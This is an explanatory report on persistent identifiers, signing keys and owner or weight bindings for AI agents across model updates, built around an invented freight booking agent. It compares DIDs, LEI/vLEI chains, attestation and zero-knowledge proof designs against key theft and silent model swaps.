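# Persistent Identifiers and Key Continuity for AI Agents Across Model Updates

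## Identifiers, keys and what an update changes

A persistent identifier for an AI agent is a name that keeps referring to the same agent when its parts change. An agent here is a deployed AI system that acts for someone, and it consists of a model, its instructions, tools and memory, and the software that runs it. Operators replace all of these from time to time, and a company that deals with an agent for months needs to know whether the agent writing to it today is the one it agreed to deal with. Cryptographic keys solve part of this problem. They let the agent sign its messages so that outsiders can check them, and with the right arrangements the operator can replace an old or stolen key and keep the name.

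Most agents do not yet have their own identifier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. If five agents share one key, a service cannot use the key to determine which of them placed an order.

### A booking agent over 400 days

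In an invented example, a freight firm runs a booking agent that reserves container slots and truck appointments at a port terminal. The terminal lets the agent book on credit and bills the firm at the end of the month, so a forged or careless booking costs somebody money before any person looks at it. The firm is the agent's operator, which deploys the agent and controls its configuration. The terminal is the counterparty, which deals with the agent and must decide how far to rely on it.

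- Day 1: the firm creates the agent's identifier and its first signing key, and the terminal opens a credit account under that identifier.
- Day 90: the firm replaces the agent's model with a newer one. The identifier and the key stay as they were.
- Day 150: a thief copies the signing key. The firm still has its own copy.
- Day 240: the firm sells the booking service, agent included, to another company.
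- Day 400: the new owner retires the agent.

The identifier can stay the same throughout. The agent changes on day 90 but keeps its keys. On day 150, the only change is in the number of people who can sign in the agent's name.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, the hash. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its guide to key management that it should be computationally infeasible to find data that produces a given hash, or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. If the terminal keeps the hash of the agent's instruction file from day 1, it can therefore check on day 200 whether the firm has handed over the same file. If the hashes don't match, the terminal can't tell from them whether the firm rewrote the whole file or only moved a comma.

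A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Signing software uses the private key and a message to compute a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If someone changes "two containers" to "twenty" in transit, the check fails. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) bases its proposal for agent identity on the fact that an attacker without the private key cannot forge a signature that passes this check. All of the protection depends on the attacker not having that key. NIST compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe is no use against someone who knows the combination.

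A public key is only a number, so the terminal needs a reason to connect it with the freight firm. A certificate provides that reason. It is a statement, signed by a third party called a certification authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. The terminal then relies on the authority's checks. Under NIST's guide, a device or a software process may own a key, but a human sponsor is responsible for managing it, including replacing it when necessary. The booking agent's sponsor is someone at the freight firm and, after day 240, someone at the buyer.

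Rotation means replacing an identifier's keys while the identifier stays the same. Revocation is a declaration that others should no longer accept a key. *Controlled Identifiers v1.0*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, recommends frequent rotation as a precaution, because a stolen key is less useful if it will soon go out of use. It treats revocation as the response to a theft. On day 150 the firm needs both. It must revoke the old key so that the thief's copy stops working, and add a new one so that its agent can still sign. The firm must also change keys by a method the thief could not have used first. One such method is pre-rotation, in which the firm commits in advance to the hash of its next key.

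After the firm revokes the key, the terminal still has to decide which earlier signatures to accept. W3C points out that until the key is revoked, the thief's use of it may look exactly like the firm's own. A booking that the agent signed on day 120 should remain valid, and the terminal can accept it if it can reliably establish when the signature was made and which keys were valid then. Otherwise, the thief could sign a booking on day 160 and date it day 120, and to be safe the terminal would have to reject everything the old key ever signed.

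*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of the NIST guide, adds algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, so a long-lived agent may have to change its signature algorithm as well as its key.

The decentralized identifier (DID) is one of two data formats that come up repeatedly in proposals for agents. A DID follows a W3C format and resolves to a document listing its current public keys. W3C (2022) made version 1.0 an official web standard. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) was a Candidate Recommendation in March 2026, one stage short of a standard.

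A verifiable credential is an issuer's signed statement about a subject. Others can check it, and the issuer can revoke it. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (2026) gives the example of a university degree that a graduate holds and an employer's system checks. For the booking agent, the credential might be an insurer's statement that the operator has cargo cover.

### The parts that can change

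"The agent" sounds like one thing, but at least six things behind the identifier can change separately.

| Part | In the booking agent | A change to this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The freight firm | The sale on day 240 |
| Weights: the learned numbers that make up a model and largely determine how it responds | The model that reads requests and decides what to book | The new model on day 90 |
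| Instructions and tools | The rule "never exceed the credit limit"; the connection to the terminal's booking system | The firm edits one line of the rules |
| Memory | Past bookings, unfinished jobs, the terminal's preferences | A clean-up deletes old records |
| Running copy | The process answering the terminal at this moment | The firm starts a second copy for a busy week |
| Host | The server under that process | The firm moves to another cloud provider |

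An update here means any change to the weights, instructions, tools or software of an agent that keeps operating. The changes users notice are not always new weights. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its work had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three changes to the product around the model, and that the weights had not changed. One was an instruction to be less wordy, added on April 16, which in combination with other prompt changes hurt the quality of the agent's code. Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Another was a bug that kept clearing the model's earlier thinking at every turn of a resumed session, which made it "seem forgetful and repetitive", according to the company statement quoted in Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality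 reports* (2026). Anthropic says that neither its internal use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. In a case like this, a terminal that asked the firm only whether it had changed the model would have been told, truthfully, that it had not.

An instruction can have much worse effects than poor code. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X after a software update, and its maker, xAI, blamed a faulty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The account kept the same name throughout.

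Running copies raise a different difficulty because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Flanagan (2026) recounts in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that working groups at the November 2026 meeting of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, were still sorting out the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one instance of it. If two copies of the booking agent each treat the whole credit limit as available, the terminal can end up with twice the exposure it agreed to, even though both copies use the same valid identifier.

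Proposals disagree about which of these parts must stay the same for the agent to count as the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines the agent by three parts: a record of its identity, its memory, and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the software that drives it and the host are all replaceable. In a pure migration, the identity record and the body keep their versions, and memory may grow but not start afresh. The agent on day 91 is therefore the same agent as on day 89. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that instead places a hash of the model's parameters in the identifier's document, so that any modification of the model invalidates the identity. Under that framework, the firm has a new agent on day 90, and the terminal should presumably reconsider the credit.

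Either answer is valid, and the issuer of the identifier chooses between them, but problems arise when the counterparty assumes the other one. W3C gives an everyday example. A school uses an identifier for "the teacher of Intro to Computer Science", which could mean a particular person or whoever teaches the course this year. The ambiguity is harmless until someone attaches a criminal conviction to the identifier. Similarly, "the firm's booking agent" could mean one configured system with a track record, or whatever system the firm currently uses for bookings. Under the second reading, a good payment history carries over when the firm changes systems, but a record of careful bookings may not.

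### What a valid signature shows

On day 91 the terminal receives a booking request, checks the signature against the agent's public key and finds it valid. This confirms that somebody in control of the private key signed the request and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the old model, the new model or a person wrote it. A clerk at the freight firm with access to the signing software could have typed it.

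This gap follows from sound engineering. A malicious message can manipulate a model that reads messages from strangers, so careful designs keep the key out of the model's reach. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design that treats the model and everything it starts as untrusted. A separate program holds the keys and signs, and the software around the model supplies the address of the service for which the signature is valid, taking it from the live connection. The model can request an action but can't copy the key or redirect the signature. The firm can therefore swap the model on day 90 without changing the signer, and the signatures before and after come from the same key.

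The operator may not know for certain which model it is running either, because many agents send their requests to a model on someone else's servers. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) considers a coding agent whose remote service advertises one model but hides its weights, logs and request routing. If the service answers with a different model, which the paper calls model substitution, an outsider can only look for signs in the agent's behavior. Those signs are evidence about the model but don't prove which weights ran. The booking agent would sign the substitute model's output as it would any other output.

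Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between container and content, noting that current methods authenticate the token or certificate but not the weights, the system prompt or the intent behind the next action. According to Sporny and colleagues, anyone can transfer control of a DID by handing over the secret key, and cryptography alone cannot reveal that a second party has a copy. They advise anyone relying on a long-lived identifier to check regularly that the intended party still controls it, and to seek further evidence when the stakes are high. Between the theft on day 150 and the revocation, the terminal could verify every signature correctly and still ship the thief's containers.

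### Is this the same identity, and will it act the same way?

In relying on the agent, the terminal expects that someone will pay the bill and that the agent will book sensibly without supervision. These expectations depend on different kinds of continuity.

Key continuity means that a counterparty can verify that the transfer of control from an earlier key to the present one was authorized. This helps establish whether the identity is the same. Behavioral continuity means that an updated agent acts as it did before in the respects a counterparty relies on. It cannot require identical output because, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, even unchanged weights can give different outputs for the same input. For the terminal, it means something like the agent staying within the credit limit, cancelling unneeded slots in time and not booking the same container twice.

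Key continuity and behavioral continuity can each exist without the other. On day 90 key continuity is complete, because the key has not changed, but behavioral continuity is an open question. If instead the thief destroyed the firm's copy of the key and the firm had prepared no way to authorize a new one, the agent would book exactly as it did the day before, but the terminal would have no cryptographic evidence that it was the same agent.

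Zhao and Zhao distinguish preserving an agent's identity and records from preserving its behavior. Their prototype, Enoch, kept its installed identity, memory and task records when they moved it to another host, replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude, and changed the chat service. In a further supervised test, it completed five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse. They tested only their own software, on a few bounded tasks, and they say the results "do not establish behavioral equivalence".

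*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), their companion benchmark, gives a reason for the caution. Zhao and Zhao installed written identities in agents and questioned them across 48 combinations of identity and model. The agents named the identity that preceded theirs in the lineage in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but in only one when asked to describe themselves and where they came from in four sentences. The stored record was present in every case, and its effect on what the agents said depended heavily on the question. These results rest on a single answer per condition, and describing oneself is a very different task from booking freight. The benchmark also excludes cryptographic identity.

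Key continuity can hold even when the company behind the key changes, as in the sale on day 240. If the firm properly authorizes the buyer's key, the terminal's software reports no fault, yet a different company now owes the money. Sporny and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a sole trader turns the business into a limited company and keeps using the same DID. The owner sees it as the same business, but to the tax authority it is a new entity. They write that it is up to a supplier to decide whether the change matters, and that in many cases it won't as long as the bills get paid. A terminal that gave credit based on the freight firm's accounts would probably want to know about the sale.

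## Tying an agent's identifier to its operator

If the terminal cares most about who will pay, the identifier can be tied to the freight firm. The agent's identity record then names the firm as owner, and the firm can change the model, prompts and tools without updating that record.

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of holding an agent to account: watching what it does, giving it a public reputation, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing a harmful action to a person or organization that the law can hold responsible. It makes the stronger claim that only tracing gives an injured party a legal remedy, because the other three leave nobody to sue. If the agent books forty slots by mistake on day 100, the terminal needs a company to bill, and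 a hash of the model's weights doesn't identify one.

An owner record also survives the switch to the new model on day 90, as does the firm's payment history. No new authority has to vouch for the firm, because companies already appear in registries that others maintain. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 27, 2026, similarly calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them, and for developers to build on existing identity standards.

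### Proof of control over a domain name

The cheapest registry to use is the domain name system, which computers use to find the address behind a name such as a company's website. Typically, the firm publishes the agent's public key in a record under its domain. The terminal looks up the record, sends the agent a random number to sign, and checks the signature against the published key. Only someone able to edit the domain's records could have put the key there.

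Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that one such proposal, DNSid, would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name. Its developer, Innovation Labs, has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body, but submission alone does not make it a standard. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined the group's advisory council in July 2026. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, a company that runs domain registries and would presumably gain if agents needed domain names.

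Such a check shows the terminal that whoever controls the domain vouches for the agent. It does not identify the company, and a fraudster can register a name one letter away from the firm's. The proof is therefore much more useful to a terminal that already has the firm's domain on a signed contract than to one dealing with the firm for the first time. Domains also expire, and a stranger may then register them.

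### A Legal Entity Identifier in the owner field

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity, such as a company. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a nonprofit, runs the system and a public lookup service. Financial regulators require LEIs for reporting derivatives trades. Some electronic bills of lading and customs declarations use them too, so the freight firm may well have one.

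*AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) specifies how an agent could carry its owner's LEI. AGTP, the Agent Transfer Protocol, is Hood's proposed protocol for agents. The LEI document is an individual Internet-Draft dated October 30, 2026. It has no standing at the IETF, and Hood is still inviting feedback from GLEIF.

The terminal would check the owner as follows:

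1. It takes the agent's identifier from the request and retrieves the agent's identity document.
2. It verifies the signature of whoever issued that document.
3. It reads the LEI in the owner field.
4. It looks up the LEI with GLEIF and compares the company's name and status with what it expected.

Hood requires the lookup to be independent of anything the agent's operator controls, since an operator that supplied both the agent and the confirmation would be vouching for itself. Step 2 still has a weak point, because LEIs are public and anyone can copy the freight firm's code. If the issuer of the identity document did not check that the firm owns the agent, a stranger's agent could carry the firm's LEI and pass.

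### From GLEIF to the agent

The verifiable LEI (vLEI) deals with copied codes by giving the company a credential that only works with the company's own keys. GLEIF already operates this system for companies and their officers. Hood adds the last link, from the company to the agent.

1. **GLEIF** controls a root identifier, on which the rest of the chain depends. Several keys, held in secure hardware at separate locations, must sign together.
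2. **An accredited issuer** receives a delegated identifier from GLEIF. Under GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026), the issuer needs at least three signers, with a threshold of two, so one corrupt employee cannot issue credentials alone.
3. **The freight firm** receives a credential from that issuer, linked to its LEI.
4. **An officer of the firm**, perhaps its chief information officer, receives a credential for that role from the firm or from the issuer on the firm's behalf.
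5. **The booking agent** appears by its identifier in an authorization credential that the officer issues. This credential may set limits, for example on how much money the agent can commit.

The terminal checks that the authorization names this agent and covers the request, and that the company's LEI matches the owner field. It then verifies the signatures back to GLEIF, confirms that the issuer is still accredited, and checks for revocations. Hood does not let it reuse an old revocation check. An attacker who took over an accredited issuer could produce fraudulent credentials that would pass these checks until somebody noticed and GLEIF or the issuer acted.

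None of the data fields in this binding describes the model, so the chain is the same on day 91 as on day 89. But a change of staff can break it. Suppose the officer who authorized the agent leaves on day 120. Hood says the role credential should then be revoked. The agent would fail the terminal's check until another officer authorized it, even though nothing in the agent had changed. A firm that uses this design needs to put its agents on the checklist for departing officers.

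### What each check proves

Hood arranges the available checks in a ladder of three rungs and requires the counterparty to state which one it applied. In terms of the booking agent, they are:

| Check | What it proves | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal's own customer checks | The terminal has itself vetted the firm | The terminal applies its policy for unknown counterparties |
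| LEI in the owner field | The issuer of the agent's identity document recorded the firm as owner, and the firm is in GLEIF's registry with the recorded status | A mismatched or lapsed LEI makes the result invalid. If GLEIF is unreachable, the result is indeterminate, and the terminal may fall back on saved registry data up to a stated age |
| vLEI credential | The firm holds a credential from an accredited issuer, bound to this agent; role credentials also show which officer authorized it | A broken chain or a revocation makes the result invalid. If the key records are unreachable, the result is indeterminate |

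The terminal may accept an indeterminate result, but it must record that it did so and cannot relabel the result as valid. An attacker who takes GLEIF's service offline therefore gains only what the terminal's fallback policy already allows, though this could still be a lot if the policy accepts month-old registry data for large bookings.

Hood describes each rung of the ladder as proving more than the one before. For credit decisions, I would rank the terminal's own checks higher than the ladder does, because they can include the firm's accounts and payment references, while an LEI or vLEI doesn't show whether the firm can pay.

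The checks are most useful together. On day 1 the terminal can vet the firm's finances itself, and from then on it can use the vLEI to confirm that each request comes from an agent of that firm. Hood also lets a counterparty demand proof of domain control alongside the vLEI.

### Government and standards work in 2026

No government source cited here settles on a single registry for agents' owners. In the United States, NIST published a concept paper on February 5, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), an initial public draft that proposes a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST asked whether agents' identities should be short-lived or fixed, and whether to tie them to hardware, software or organizational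 boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

NIST's August post tends to favor tying an agent's identifier to its operator, but it is nonbinding guidance, and the demonstration project was still in preparation. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that, according to intelligence official Doug Cossa, federal agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of their own agents.

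China has gone further toward a national scheme. On June 26 its market regulator released the country's first national standard on connecting AI agents. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and aims to create a unified identity management framework for all agents. A paper by He and colleagues describes a state-operated identity system that links agents to verified people or organizations. They had built the system and scheduled its public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but the paper predates the launch and contains no usage figures. Linking an agent was legally voluntary when they wrote, although they acknowledge that pressure to link would grow as more services demanded it.

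### A silent change of model

An owner record does not reveal a change of model. The firm can replace a reliable model with an error-prone one, and the terminal will still check the same valid chain. But the firm that chooses the model also answers for the result, so it has a reason to test an update if it must pay for forty mistaken bookings. The spending limit in the officer's authorization also applies whichever model is running.

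That reply assumes that the firm is solvent and that the loss is large enough to be worth pursuing. A spending limit won't stop an agent from booking the wrong days within that limit. The terminal could require the firm by contract to announce model changes, but it would then depend on the firm being honest and knowing which model its supplier was running.

### Operators without a legal identifier

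A bank probably already has an LEI, but a haulier with two trucks may not. For the full vLEI chain, the haulier would also have to engage an accredited issuer, run or rent the key infrastructure, and issue role credentials. If terminals offered credit only to agents with a vLEI, small operators could lose business for reasons unrelated to how well their agents behave.

Hood answers that adoption can proceed in stages, with an LEI in the owner field as the smallest step. A domain name is another option. Neither helps much when a private person's agent buys a train ticket. NIST concedes that consumer agents are harder, because a business has little or no control over their identity and may struggle to tell an agent from a human when the two share a password. Work on agent credentials bound to users' identities is at an early stage. The objection is a good reason not to make LEIs compulsory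 for every agent, but it does not rule out other ways of identifying the operator.

### Tracking, and a design that hides the operator

Flanagan worries that identifiers for agents will let services connect a person's activities. In one of her examples, a traveler asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and allows for a job interview that the traveler's current employer doesn't know about. No single service needs all of this information, but services that can link the requests to the same owner could combine it. She adds that a service can confirm an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it.

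The freight firm has less to fear, since its existence is already public. But its officer may worry about a vLEI chain that gives every counterparty the name of a person to contact or blame.

He and colleagues offer a way to keep the operator accountable without showing its identity to the businesses it deals with. They call it split-knowledge binding. One Chinese government agency knows who the operator is, another knows which agent belongs to which reference number, and neither can connect the agent to a name alone. For a self-employed haulier, it would work like this:

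1. The haulier passes an identity check, including a face scan, with a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number and confirms that the person is real, but withholds the name.
2. The State Information Center issues the haulier a DID. The haulier registers the agent's public key, and the center issues a credential linking the key to the DID.
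3. When the terminal demands proof, the agent presents a fresh one derived from the credential. The terminal learns that a verified person stands behind the agent, and keeps the proof as evidence.
4. If a dispute leads to a valid legal order, the authorities compel the center to surrender the reference number, and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

Companies follow a similar process, but use a business registration service instead of the ministry. A data breach at the terminal would expose no names from this system, and a breach at one agency would expose only half of the link.

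The protection depends on institutions, however, and both agencies belong to the same state. He and colleagues, who include staff of the organizations involved, say that the state can compel both agencies and that no technical control blocks an improper request. They concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint those parties too. The strength of the privacy protection therefore depends on whether courts effectively restrain the authorities, which He and colleagues decline to judge for China.

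Businesses can also still track an agent under this design, because its public identifier is the same everywhere and services can pool their records of it. The pooled records have no name attached, but if the agent books one household's appointments, they may still identify the household. The State Information Center can also group all of one person's agents under the same reference number.

Hiding the operator also creates problems for counterparties. Someone can pay a stand-in to pass the identity check once and then link any number of agents to that identity, so tracing an agent may lead to a real person who isn't responsible for it. A business that bans one agent cannot tell whether its owner has returned with another. A terminal that loses money must go through a legal process to find out whom to claim against. It might accept prepaid bookings from such an agent, but it could hardly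 offer monthly credit to a customer it cannot invoice.

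## Tying an agent's identifier to its weights, code or configuration

The terminal can use an owner record to determine whom to bill, but the record is less useful for judging whether the agent will book sensibly without supervision. By day 89, the terminal has seen three months of careful bookings and may have stopped checking them by hand. Those bookings came from one model with one set of instructions. If the firm puts a different model behind the same identifier on day 90, the new model takes over a reputation based on the old model's bookings.

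On this view, a different system should get a different identifier, and the terminal should start again with a small credit limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes the abuse this would prevent: an operator registers a valid DID, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of a stolen key, which lets the thief run any program and sign its output as the agent.

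To prevent this, the identifier has to depend on the system itself. The operator can publish a hash of the weights, supply an attestation of what a machine has loaded, or prove that a particular program produced a particular output. Each option gives the terminal better evidence than the one before, but usually requires more resources.

### A published hash of the weights

The simplest method is for the firm to hash the model's weights file and put the hash in the agent's identity document. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a hash, covering the model's parameters and the software version, as one field in a much larger record. The paper presents a design and a demonstration software kit but reports no measurements.

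Later papers disagree about what the hash does. As mentioned earlier, Otsuka and colleagues read the framework as one in which a changed model invalidates the identity, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* calls the same hash "inert metadata".

The framework is closer to the second reading. Huang and colleagues list the hash among the agent's core attributes, next to the date of the last update and the agent's current status. Their record also has a field explaining how the operator can securely update the model. The operator deactivates the DID when retiring the agent and revokes it if someone steals the keys. They don't say that a new model hash ends the identity.

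The stricter reading has some support in the statement that a long-lived agent keeps its ID "as long as core attributes and memory persist", since the model hash is a core attribute. But the update date and status are also core attributes, and they have to change during an agent's life, so the statement can hardly mean that every core attribute must stay fixed.

The model hash could fairly be called inert in the framework's worked examples, too. In the sample access rule, a database checks the agent's role, certified skills, compliance certificate and permitted tools, but not its model hash. A counterparty could add that check and decide for itself what a mismatch means.

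Even then, the terminal could confirm only that the firm had published that hash. It cannot check which weights answered its request, so a firm that wanted to hide the change on day 90 could leave the old hash in place. An outside issuer could vouch for the hash, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out that an attacker who took over the issuer could also vouch for a swapped model, and no run-time check would expose the swap.

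### Attestation of what is loaded

An attestation is signed evidence, often from hardware, about what software or model is running. Otsuka and colleagues describe a common form for cloud software, which uses a standard called SPIFFE and a program called SPIRE on each server. Before issuing a credential to another program, SPIRE checks facts such as the account that program runs under and the hash of its container image, the software package it started from. A rogue program on the same server therefore can't get the booking agent's credential just by requesting it.

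Whether this covers the model depends on where the firm keeps the weights. If they are inside the container image, new weights change the image's hash. If the program downloads the weights after it starts, changing them doesn't affect the hash. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* therefore treats SPIFFE as evidence about infrastructure, not about which weights are running.

A trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor, can hash the weights as it loads them and sign the hash with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. If the agent's own signing key exists only inside the same protected area, the terminal can connect a signed booking to the attested weights. The terminal then has to trust the chip maker and the software inside the protected area. The operator also needs suitable hardware, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* leaves such hardware out of its design so that more operators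 can use the design.

### BAID: the program as the identity

Lin and colleagues treat the program itself as the agent's identity. Their design, Binding Agent ID (BAID), builds the agent's identifier from a hash of the program code, a hash of the security configuration, a user identifier and a readable name. The user records the agent's identifier on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite.

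A recorded hash doesn't show that the program actually ran. For that, BAID uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that this program turned certain inputs into a certain output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the private inputs or running the program again. A session has three stages:

1. The agent's software compares a fresh image of the operator's face with a stored template and proves that the two are similar enough.
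2. It proves that its configuration file matches the hash on the blockchain.
3. At each turn of the conversation, it proves that the registered program processed the incoming message and produced the stated result. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a turn.

The terminal needs to check only the last proof. If the thief who copies the key on day 150 runs a different program, they can still sign messages but can't produce a valid proof.

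The face check is a poor fit for the booking agent, which may have to work at night with nobody in front of a camera. The check may also be weaker than it looks, because the published formula requires only that two sets of numbers match. A thief who had the stored template could apparently submit it in place of the fresh image.

Lin and colleagues measured their prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory:

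| Stage | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

A three-turn session therefore takes about 2 minutes and 42 seconds to prove and less than a tenth of a second to check. The quick check suits the terminal, which may deal with hundreds of agents. At the same rate, a twenty-turn exchange would take nearly 14 minutes to prove, which is fine for booking a container slot for next week but not for a truck waiting at the gate. The test program took less than 20 milliseconds per stage without the proofs, so a full booking agent would probably be slower.

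The proofs also grow by about 250 KB with each turn, so a 100-turn session would end with a proof of roughly 25 MB if the growth continued. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues describe the size as constant, at 150 to 250 KB, which is inconsistent with their measurements.

BAID is less clear about upgrades. The owner can call an update function that changes the agent's recorded attributes and logs the time and version. But the identifier contains the hash of the code, so new code should produce a new identifier, and Lin and colleagues do not say whether the agent keeps the old one. Possibly the agent's blockchain account keeps its address while the identifier stored in it changes. A terminal that had saved the address would then treat the upgrade as a change to the same agent, but one that had saved the identifier would treat the upgraded agent as a different agent.

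Updating an agent costs less than registering a new one. In tests, an update used 128,837 units of gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation, while a new registration used 507,763.

The larger gap for the terminal is that the registered program is only the software around the language model, which runs on a remote server. BAID can prove that a reply came from a particular server, such as OpenAI's, and that nobody altered it on the way, but it can't prove which weights produced it. If the supplier replaces the model behind the same address on day 90, the program, configuration and server name all stay the same, and so does the agent's identifier.

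### Weights computed from a private key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, makes the weights part of the agent's identity by computing them from its private key. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights. It takes in five numbers at a time, keeps sixteen as its internal state and outputs five.

HKDF generates the network's weights from the private key, without any training. It is a standard function that stretches a secret into as many random-looking bytes as needed and always returns the same bytes for the same secret. In symbols, W = HKDF(sk, tag), where W is the full set of weights, sk is the private key and tag is a fixed label.

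When creating the agent, the operator proves, without revealing the key, that the public key and the hash of the weights both come from the same private key. A program on Solana, a public blockchain, stores the public key and the hash. It accepts each later step only if:

- the weights used in the step match the stored hash;
- the step starts from the state in which the previous one ended;
- the network, run with those weights, produces the new state;
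- the agent's key has signed the new state.

The operator proves the link between key and weights only once, at creation. Later checks rely on the stored hash, since repeating the derivation would take time and add no security.

Suzuki ran the agent on Solana's test network for 2.36 days, with a step about every 20 minutes, and the program accepted all 166 steps. The software on the operator's machine restarted twice, once after a network outage, and resumed from the recorded state both times. In a separate timing test on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, each proof took about 39 seconds.

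Suzuki also tried a substitution, changing the operator's software so that it used different weights with the genuine key. The Solana program rejected the step because the hash did not match. This result is the most relevant one for the terminal because the freight firm has the key. An ordinary signature check would stop an outsider without the key, but it would have accepted the firm's swap. The test shows that the deployed check works against this attack, but Suzuki wrote the attacks and held all the keys, so it was not a trial against an independent attacker.

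The guarantee has large gaps, and a stolen key is the worst of them. The thief can both sign with the key and compute the weights. The firm can't rotate the key, because a new key would give new weights and so a new agent. Suzuki accepts this risk and says the design has no way to recover. On day 150 the firm would have to abandon the agent and start again.

Whoever controls the host machine can also read the key or stop the agent. In the main experiment the operator chose the inputs, and a step can pass every check while processing a misleading input. The proofs can be trusted only if the software is correct and the secret data from a one-time setup was destroyed.

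### Could a trained language model work this way?

A trained language model could not use the design as it stands, because its weights must be learned through training, while HKDF produces random numbers. Suzuki replaced the small agent's weights once on the blockchain and kept its key, but the new weights were also random numbers derived from that key. The paper leaves learned weights as a separate problem.

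A more realistic version would drop the link between the key and the weights. The operator would record the hash of an already trained model and prove at each step that this model ran. The terminal would still be protected against an unannounced change of model, and the firm could replace a stolen key without changing the model.

The difficulty is how long the proofs take to generate. Suzuki expects proving time to grow roughly in line with the amount of arithmetic, once arithmetic takes up most of that time. A language model with 7 billion weights has about 17 million times as many weights as Suzuki's agent. If one millisecond of the 39 seconds was spent on the small network's arithmetic, the same method would need more than four hours for each token (a word or word fragment). Proof systems designed for neural networks may greatly reduce this time. The cost of checking a proof on the blockchain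 would stay about the same.

Suzuki notes a less demanding option for a network this small, which is to publish the weights and let anyone rerun each step. If the firm used a model with public weights, a terminal could in principle rerun a sample of bookings. It would need the complete input and a record of any random choices the software made while generating the answer. Its machines would also have to reproduce the firm's arithmetic exactly. Suzuki's agent uses integer arithmetic so that other machines can do this.

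### Harmless changes that alter the hash

Suppose the firm converts its model's weights to a less precise number format so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Many of the stored numbers change slightly, and the hash changes completely. The agent may well make the same bookings as before, though the firm would have to test this.

For Suzuki's agent, the blockchain stores a hash of 416 32-bit numbers, but the network uses only the lowest 15 bits of each number. If someone altered the other 17 bits, the agent would fail the hash check even though its outputs would be exactly the same.

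If any change of hash ended the agent's identity, converting a file would be enough to make the firm lose its payment history. The firm would also have a reason to delay security fixes. A firm whose agent had a bad record could change one weight to get a new identity without that record. BAID makes this harder by linking each agent to its user's blockchain account and keeping an audit trail when the user removes an agent.

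### Harmful changes that leave the hash alone

Anthropic says the complaints about Claude Code followed changes outside the model's weights, and xAI says the same of Grok's antisemitic posts. If so, a hash of the weights would have been the same before and after. Deleting the booking agent's rule "never exceed the credit limit" could do more damage than replacing its model.

The obvious remedy is to hash the instructions and tool list as well. BAID's configuration hash covers behavioral rules and security policies, so it would change if the firm deleted a credit rule stored there, but also if somebody corrected a typo.

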